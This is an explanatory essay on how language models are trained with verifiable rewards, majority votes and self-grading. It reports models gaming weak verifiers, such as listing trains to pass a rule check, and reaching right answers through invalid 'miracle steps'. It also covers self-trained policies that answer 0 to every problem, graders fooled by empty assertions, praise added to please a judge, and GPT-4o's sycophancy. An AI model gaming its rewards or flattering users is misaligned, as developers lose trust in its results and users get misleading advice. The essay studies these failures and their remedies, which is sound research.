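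To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games it predicted it would lose, so a prediction replaced the rules in deciding those games. Silver and colleagues played 10% of the games to the end to test these predictions, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games it could have won. Christiano proposed similar random checks for human oversight, but these checks used the rules of Go instead of human judgment.

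### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A mathematics problem with a known answer allows a similar check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason without human demonstrations or a reward model. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The developers suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because those solutions often leave out steps such as checking one's work.

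The model was trained on two rule-based rewards with equal weight, one for accuracy and one for format. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer with a reference answer or from running a program's tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of computing.

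For each question, the policy generated 16 answers. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the correct answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

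R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, ending well above the average human competitor's score. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

Having people judge the answers would have been too expensive. The run used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At $1 per judgement, human labels would have cost $5.3 million, while DeepSeek put the run's computing cost at $202,000.

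The automatic check also let the developers loosen the KL penalty. Every 400 steps, they replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes but did not limit how far it could move over the whole of training. This would be dangerous with a frozen reward model, but an answer key does not become less accurate as the policy changes.

### Why curated examples came back

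R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. Neither fault lowered the reward if the answer was right and the tags were in place. The model was also poor at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered.

DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The developers collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model learned from these "cold-start" examples.
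2. Reinforcement learning followed on checkable tasks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The resulting model generated many solutions, and the developers kept the correct ones. They trained the base model again on about 600,000 of these reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing and translation.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with preference rewards.

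The table shows how three scores changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses an AI judge to compare answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 and reinforcement learning had yet to begin | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
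| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold-start examples made the model far better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then recovered most of the loss. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered coding performance.

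### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps. Automatic checks supplied the reward for mathematics, coding and logic, and DeepSeek added general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. According to the paper, longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell. Testing on these problems revealed a fault that didn't show in the reward model's score, but it would not detect reward hacking that didn't harm the model's coding.

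This reverses the order in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where human judgements were most frequent at the start. R1 was trained on preferences late and briefly, after most of its learning. Those preferences were also only indirectly human, because DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model. A separate safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

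The short final phase probably accounts for much of the 25-point rise on AlpacaEval, since the earlier steps did not include training on general requests. R1 also rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but AI judges scored both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such judges rate highly. Human votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between anonymous models' answers, offer some independent support. R1 shared first place there in January 2025, after an adjustment for style.

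### What people still supplied

R1's checkable training data consisted of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Each problem needed a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them, so the choice of reward also determined which problems the model was trained on.

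Many competition programming problems had no public tests. DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate tests, discarded those that people's correct submissions failed, and kept those that caught incorrect submissions. The evidence that the tests worked therefore came from people, who had written the submissions for another purpose.

The developers also wrote the output rules, such as the requirement to put a final answer in a box. The base model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and code. DeepSeek found that some web pages in this data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero used no human demonstrations during reinforcement learning, but it started with far more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero.

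### When the check is wrong

A checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Mathematics checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers rewritten in an equivalent form. Software tests err more often by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

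If the errors are random, their effect depends on

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer then gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so J is 0.7. Training still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it rose to 75.9%.

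Checker errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much worse. Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, built a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python". The policy trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Weak tests do not always lead to this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a stricter set (about a hundred). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about half of the solutions that passed them but failed the stricter tests were actually wrong. Yet the two groups of models scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks.

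The share of wrongly rewarded programs also stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The trained model was being rewarded for programs with ordinary bugs and had not learned to look for gaps in the tests. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did find that exploitation grew. They gave models descriptions of several trains and asked for a rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weak checker tests only whether the rule gives each listed train the right direction, so a model can pass without finding any rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

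The repair was to rename the trains before checking the answer. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names does not. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. With the weak checker, a gap between the two scores appeared midway through training and kept widening. With the stricter one, it stayed near zero. They also found the shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and GPT-5-mini used it more when it had more computing for reasoning, from no cases at the lowest setting to 84 at the highest. (Learned cheating can also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks.)

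Even a flawless checker can test the wrong thing. Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, checks whether a proof of a given statement is valid. Gupta and Joshi point out that it cannot check whether the statement expresses the problem people meant to pose. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules define the goal.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model they had trained on final answers alone. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one solution with a correct answer and sound reasoning on only 26.7% of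 AIME 2024 problems. Its score was much higher when only the answer had to be correct.

Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle steps" for sudden jumps from a confused derivation to the right answer. They asked the model for answers without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely guesses. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of faulty reasoning. This suggests the model had memorised some answers during pretraining, though the evidence is only a correlation.

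They then replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a list of requirements for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, and the share of problems with a sound solution rose to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which solutions were sound, and it agreed well with human experts in a separate test. But it had also written the requirements and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. This method also brings back a frozen reward model, which Mang and colleagues warn may misjudge new kinds of valid reasoning as the policy improves.

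Scoring each step separately could make the reward more precise, because a single reward for the final answer encourages wrong steps in solutions that reach the correct answer and discourages right steps in solutions that don't. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by another model and found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right.

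### Checking the checker

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete record of answers and rewards can be insufficient to tell which accepted answers are correct. It proposes auditing some of the answers and using the resulting anchor labels to correct training, which worked in simple simulated problems. Replacing the answer key with a majority vote of the model's own answers would remove even the reference an ordinary checker uses.

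A developer can find some faults before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and compared the weak tests' verdicts with those of the stricter tests. The comparison predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, recommends being suspicious of tasks that no model solves. These tasks may be hard, but often the reference solution and the checker share a mistake, so the checker rejects every correct answer. The models' developers trust such a task only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

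### How recent developers divide the training

Published training recipes now give checkable tasks a much larger role. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the primary stage. A separate software engineering stage follows, then RLHF to improve instruction-following and general conversation quality.

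Preference training can still undo earlier gains. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, used human preference data and a language model as the reward model. Running preference training both with and without step-by-step reasoning reduced instruction-following so much that the developers could not fully recover the gains from verifiable rewards. They kept only the version with reasoning.

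Other developers avoid a strict order by training specialists, each in one area with its own data and rewards. A final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the words the specialists would choose at each point in them. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same approach after an initial round of supervised training and verifiable rewards.

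*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that in the second round of this process for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a specialist in alignment had a 30% share, three specialists in images and video had 20% each, and an earlier copy of the model had the remaining 10%, to preserve what the model already knew. This final training uses no checker. Some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, so in the first round the developers kept the model from step 30.

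## Language models that train on their own judgements

In self-training, a model supplies its own reward. Unlike an answer key or a set of tests, this reward can change as the policy changes. One method rewards an answer if it matches the model's most common answer. Another has the model judge whether its own answer is correct. In experiments, both have performed about as well as training on known answers for a while, but their performance then collapsed while the reward kept rising.

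### Rewarding the most common answer

If a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, because mistakes tend to scatter over different answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a training method on this, which they call self-rewarded training. Each step works as follows:

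1. The policy writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one for each problem.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy once on these rewards.

The method takes a new vote at every step, so a better policy should produce better labels, which should improve the policy again. It needs no more computing than reinforcement learning on known answers, which also samples dozens of solutions per problem.

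Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, and with 919 from older rounds of the AIME competition, its best scores matched those from training on the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it at first improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. With each set, the peak score was about twice the starting model's.

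### The collapse

On DAPO, the self-trained policy's accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the policy trained on correct answers kept improving gradually. At its peak, the self-trained policy reached about 75% of the other policy's final score. Training on MATH also collapsed if it continued for more than two passes through the problems.

The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as accuracy fell. The objective included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 would have subtracted just 0.1 from the reward. When Shafayat and colleagues read the policy's outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem.

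The worked example below shows why this earns full reward. An honest policy tries to solve three problems, while another policy always answers 0.

| Problem | Correct answer | Honest policy's most common answer | Honest policy's average reward | Average reward for always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 12, in 90% of samples | 0.9 | 1 |
| Medium | 35 | 35, in 60% of samples | 0.6 | 1 |
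| Hard | 8 | 6, in 40% of samples | 0.4 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.63 | 1 |

The policy that always writes 0 is wrong on every problem, but it earns a reward of 1, which is more than the honest policy earns for a vote that is right on two problems out of three. A policy that solved every problem on every attempt would earn the same reward, but always writing 0 is much easier to learn.

GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, adds to the pressure to agree because it scores each answer relative to its group. If 9 of 16 answers agree, each of them gets a score of 0.88 and each of the others gets −1.13. If 15 agree, each gets only 0.26, but the remaining answer gets −3.87, even if it is correct. *JURY-RL* (2026) gives this as one reason that majority voting makes a policy's answers less and less varied.

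Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, after training Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions with majority votes as the reward. By step 846, the model was answering 0 to every question and earning the full reward.

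The policy could still solve some problems at that point, but training had taught it to discard the result. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of failure. The fix prevents training from directly adjusting the words of the final answer, so the reward can only change the reasoning that leads to it. The paper proves that in its mathematical model, majority voting drives every question towards one shared answer, and that the fix eliminates this collapse. The majority answer can be wrong, so a language model could still learn reasoning that leads to it.

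### A model that grades itself

Majority voting requires short answers that a program can compare, whereas a model that grades itself can also judge an essay or a piece of advice. Yuan and colleagues popularised this approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Their model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them according to written instructions, and trained to prefer the high-scoring answers to the low-scoring ones. The improved model then repeated the process. They ran only three rounds, so they did not show what would happen in a much longer run.

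Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a much longer run on a task where they could measure accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved a problem, then received the problem, its own solution, its final answer and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The grader was always the latest version of the policy, so it changed during training.

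The table shows how this works for four solutions to one problem, with made-up probabilities. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which here is −0.80.

| Solution | Probability of "Yes" | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.70 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.11 | +0.70 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.69 | +0.11 |
| D | 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.50 |

Training makes A and B more likely and D less likely. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so if A is right and B is wrong, training reinforces both equally.

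Accuracy, averaged over six runs, rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained on the correct answers. Some of this gain may have come from learning to put answers in the required format, since the starting model had no training in following instructions. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as a grader as the changing one did. With two other small models, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, as graders, accuracy peaked and then began to decline.

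Rentschler and Roberts then let the model grade itself for far longer. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to get high grades by making empty claims that its answer was "the only logical conclusion", or by repeating its final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the grader's acceptance of these answers to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever they are asked.

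Averaging the verdicts of four graders (the policy itself and frozen models from three other families) made the reward rise more smoothly but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. The policy found phrases that most of the graders accepted, so their weaknesses must have overlapped.

### Known answers in a few grading prompts

Showing the grader some correct answers did work. For a fixed share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct number in the prompt that asked the model to grade the policy's answer. The model graded the other problems without help. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run when 10% of grading prompts contained the known answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

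The logarithm in the reward may help explain why known answers for 1% of problems are enough, even though a trick that fools the grader still works on the other 99%. Suppose the grader gives a correct, honest solution a 95% chance of being right and a persuasive wrong one 99%. The trick then raises the reward by ln(0.99) − ln(0.95), or about 0.04, whenever the grader lacks the answer. When the grader has the answer, it might give the wrong solution a probability of only 0.1%, which lowers the reward by about 6.9 compared with the honest solution. If this happens on 1% of problems, the average loss is 0.069, which is more than the trick gains on the rest. With known answers for only 0.5% of problems, the average loss would be about 0.034, and the trick would raise the reward overall. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and the break-even point depends on the made-up probabilities.

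The evidence for these anchor labels is still narrow. The tests of collapse and of known answers used one small model and school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A grader given the correct number can easily detect a wrong answer. On an open-ended task, it would have to compare the policy's answer with a human example, and could more easily accept a persuasive but poor answer. The experiments also do not show how the necessary share of anchor labels changes with a larger model or a longer run.

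Training with a separate AI judge can also require an independent check on the judge's scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding praise to its predictions, for example that an operation had "completed successfully". As one of several remedies, the developers combined the judge's scores with strict automatic checks in a ratio of nine to one.

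### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Some models trained by majority voting have learned to solve problems on which their original majority was wrong. This is surprising because majority voting returns an answer the model already favours. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at whole batches of problems. A training step adds up the adjustments from hundreds of problems and applies the total to the model. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

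Wrong labels do more harm when they push the model in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 problems pushes the model 1 unit in a useful direction, and 25 wrong labels each add a push of 4 units in some other direction. If those other directions are unrelated, the wrong pushes largely cancel and add up to about 4 × √25 = 20 units, compared with 100 useful ones. With 10,000 problems and the same error rate, the wrong pushes add up to about 200 units, compared with 10,000 useful ones. But if the 25 wrong pushes all point the same way, they add up to 100 units, as much as the useful ones, and the ratio stays the same in a larger batch.

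Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and comparing the resulting updates with the true one. They estimated a cosine for each comparison, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.)

| Reward | Share of solutions with the wrong reward | Estimated cosine with the true update |
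|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random errors | 31% | 1.04 |
| Errors that penalise long correct solutions and reward short wrong ones | 10% | 0.77 |
| Errors that penalise long correct solutions and reward short wrong ones | 20% | 0.29 |
| Errors that penalise long correct solutions and reward short wrong ones | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

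When the length-based errors reached 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. The majority vote's mistakes, by contrast, behaved like random errors. On all five models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the true one, within the margin of error. The majority was wrong on 76 problems in the first training batch of their main experiment, but they estimated that the update still made correct answers more likely for 82% of those problems.

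The improvement carried over to problems outside the training set. The starting model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from resampling the unchanged model. Training on the correct answers still helped more, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on majority votes.

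These runs ended long before Shafayat and colleagues' policy collapsed, so they explain the early success better than the later failure. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many problems lead the model to the same misconception, or when training repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, because every problem then trains the model toward the same answer. The runs also used only a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

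### Which models can learn from their own votes

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with rewards for confidence, which are higher when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

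They argue that all these rewards amplify the model's existing preferences. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, training pushes that share towards 100%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training pushes the wrong answer's share towards 100% instead. Wilson and colleagues showed that, early in training, other problems in the batch can prevent this, so the two accounts may describe different stages of the same process.

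The starting model mattered just as much in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. With majority voting, only models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains, which appeared on both mathematics and science questions. Other models improved briefly or not at all. Training with a confidence reward led to collapse in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 43,500 mathematics problems with full step-by-step reasoning, after which it could improve through majority voting. It improved more if it had first trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training on the same problems without the reasoning did not work. The researchers had kept only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the method still relied on known answers, but at an earlier stage of training.

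The number and difficulty of the problems matter too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy did not collapse. The policy soon settled on one answer to each problem, and once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of problems, new disagreements keep appearing, and the policy can easily remove them by giving every problem the same answer. Small datasets were also safer in work by He and colleagues, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

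Training on easier problems delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's answers agreed most often, a selection that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Training did not collapse during three passes through these problems, and the model scored about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. This method suits a model that already solves many of the problems, but it leaves out the hardest ones, for which known answers are also likely to be scarcest.

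He and colleagues count the training steps before a model collapses and use this number to predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. A model that takes longer to collapse is a better candidate for this training, so a short run without labels can help a developer choose which model to train.

### Preventing collapse and undoing it

Another way to prevent collapse is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, define exploration as anything in the reward or training objective that keeps the policy spread over many answers. They calculated how much exploration is needed to prevent collapse and found that undoing a collapse can take more.

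Their simplest model has one question with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all answers equally often. If the leading answer starts with a share M, below one half, and the others are equally common, the policy avoids settling on the leader only if

c > n/(n − 1) × M × (1 − M)

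For ten possible answers, this gives the following values.

| Leading answer's initial share | Exploration needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (no leader) | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.178 |
| 30% | 0.233 |
| 40% | 0.267 |
| 50% or more | 0.278 |

With c at 0.2, a policy that starts with 20% probability on its leading answer stays spread out, but one that starts with 40% settles on that answer. Raising c from zero to 0.2 after a collapse would not reverse it, because reversal requires a c above 0.278. Maintaining exploration from the beginning of training therefore takes a smaller c than restoring it after a collapse. The exact values depend on the reward. For a majority vote among 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculated a lower boundary of 0.36 and an upper boundary of 0.77.

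Hwang and Hwang tested recovery with a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They slowly increased exploration, and the collapsed model began to vary its answers again when exploration reached about the predicted strength. This recovery restores variety but not accuracy, and they state that their results do not show how to repair a collapsed model.

One method for ordinary mathematics problems adds a bonus for rare answers to the reward for matching the majority. If k of G samples give the same answer, each earns a bonus of −c × ln(k/G). Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each of the seven earns 1 for matching the majority plus a bonus of 0.13c, while the eighth earns only its bonus of 2.08c. The two rewards are equal when c = 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. Above that value, the eighth sample earns more and the policy does not collapse completely.

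Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. By step 200, the policy trained without the bonus had collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. With the bonus at c = 0.6, it had collapsed on at most 2%. The bonus failed when they added it after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation, a detail that a developer could easily overlook.

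| Measure | Before training | Votes only | Votes with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one correct answer in 32 | Not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy after another model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but lost nearly all the improvement in single answers. Even when another model chose the best answer, the untrained model did better than either trained one. Hwang and Hwang also proved that, in their model of a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing but cannot make it the majority.

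Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps already point towards the final answer, and add a bonus for less predictable steps to encourage exploration. On a standard mathematics test, a small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2%, compared with 51.8% after training on correct answers. But He and colleagues classify this reward as one that amplifies a model's existing preferences, so good early results do not show that it would keep working over a long training run.

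### Graders that train with the policy

A grader could also improve along with the policy. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave one language model three tasks: writing questions with reference answers, answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and grading the answers. Training improved the model at each task in turn.

The question writer earned the highest reward for questions that were neither too easy nor too hard, meaning that the grader accepted about half of the policy's answers. The reward was the entropy of the grader's verdicts, which measures how mixed they are. The entropy is 1 bit if the grader accepts four of eight answers, 0.54 bits if it accepts seven, and zero if it accepts all eight.

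When Sun and colleagues left the grader untrained, the method worked for two cycles. In the third, the question writer began writing extremely difficult or unsolvable questions. The grader could not judge the answers, so its verdicts became effectively random. Because the question writer was rewarded for questions that drew mixed verdicts, it could exploit this randomness to earn high rewards for useless questions, and the policy stopped improving.

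Training the grader on recent questions and answers greatly reduced this problem, and the policy improved for longer. Progress eventually levelled off, apparently because of the grader's limited ability. Sun and colleagues then added real verification data, equal to 1% of an existing training set, to the grader's training in the third round. The policy's accuracy rose above what it had reached with self-generated data alone. They recommend using self-generated data for most of the training and real data near the end, which reverses the usual order of collecting human feedback first and withdrawing it later.

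Rentschler and Roberts's grader also changed with the policy, but it still failed. It shared the policy's parameters but was not trained to grade, so it changed only as a side effect of learning to solve problems. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, trained grading as a separate skill. This difference may not fully explain the results, because the experiments also used different tasks and models, but updating a grader along with the policy does not by itself make it harder to fool.

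### Which remedies still need people

The remedies differ in how many trusted answers they require and in what they leave unsolved.

| Remedy | Trusted answers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A small test set | Ends training without correcting the reward |
| Anchor labels | 1% to 10% of grading prompts | Tested on one small model and school mathematics |
| Co-trained grader | None at first, then a small amount of real data | Progress stops at the limit of the grader's ability |
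| Exploration | None | Cannot correct a wrong majority |
| Votes from a frozen copy of the starting model | None | The labels do not improve with the policy |

Early stopping is the simplest safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on other tests peaked at almost the same step, so this small set was enough to choose a stopping point. If the policy attempts each problem once, its measured accuracy is precise to within about 7 percentage points, which would reveal a collapse but could miss a slow decline. Early stopping also gives up any later gains, which on DAPO were substantial for the policy trained on correct answers.

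Anchor labels let training continue because the trusted answers influence the reward. People do not need to write new ones if a reliable answer key or automatic check exists. *JURY-RL*, for example, uses the majority vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to decide whether it is correct. Without a key or check, people have to supply the labels, which they can do only for problems they can judge.

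The evidence on frozen votes is mixed. Shafayat and colleagues collected the starting model's majority answers once and used them throughout training, which was more stable and reached comparable accuracy. Giving the same answer to every problem earns little reward under this method, because the stored answers differ between problems. But Wilson and colleagues found that the starting model's votes produced far less of the true update than fresh votes, even though they were nearly as accurate. Frozen votes may therefore be safer over a long training run but less useful at each step.

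Exploration and the early stages of grader training can run without human answers. The researchers still needed known answers to check whether these methods had worked, and Hwang and Hwang also used them to select their problems. A developer without known answers would have to look for indirect signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the reward or the KL divergence, or the same final answer appearing on many unrelated questions. These signs would have revealed the policy that answered 0 to everything. A policy that writes a different persuasive mistake for each question would be harder to catch without some answers the developer already trusts.

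## Failures in commercial training: an OpenAI release and an Anthropic experiment

The self-trained models collapsed because nothing tied their rewards to trusted answers, but adding human judgements can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

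### Users' ratings as a reward

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

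A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher, and the total reward is a weighted average of the three.

| Weight of primary signal | Weight of new signals | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.20 |
| 80% | One at 20% | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
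| 60% | Two at 20% each | 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04 |

With either new signal alone, training still favours the candid answer. With both, it favours flattery. A developer who tests each change separately would therefore miss the problem. (Not all of OpenAI's changes were reward signals, so the real interaction was more complicated.)

OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and regret the advice six months later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

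### Good test results and a few doubts

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests were generally good, including those on the model's behaviour. None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

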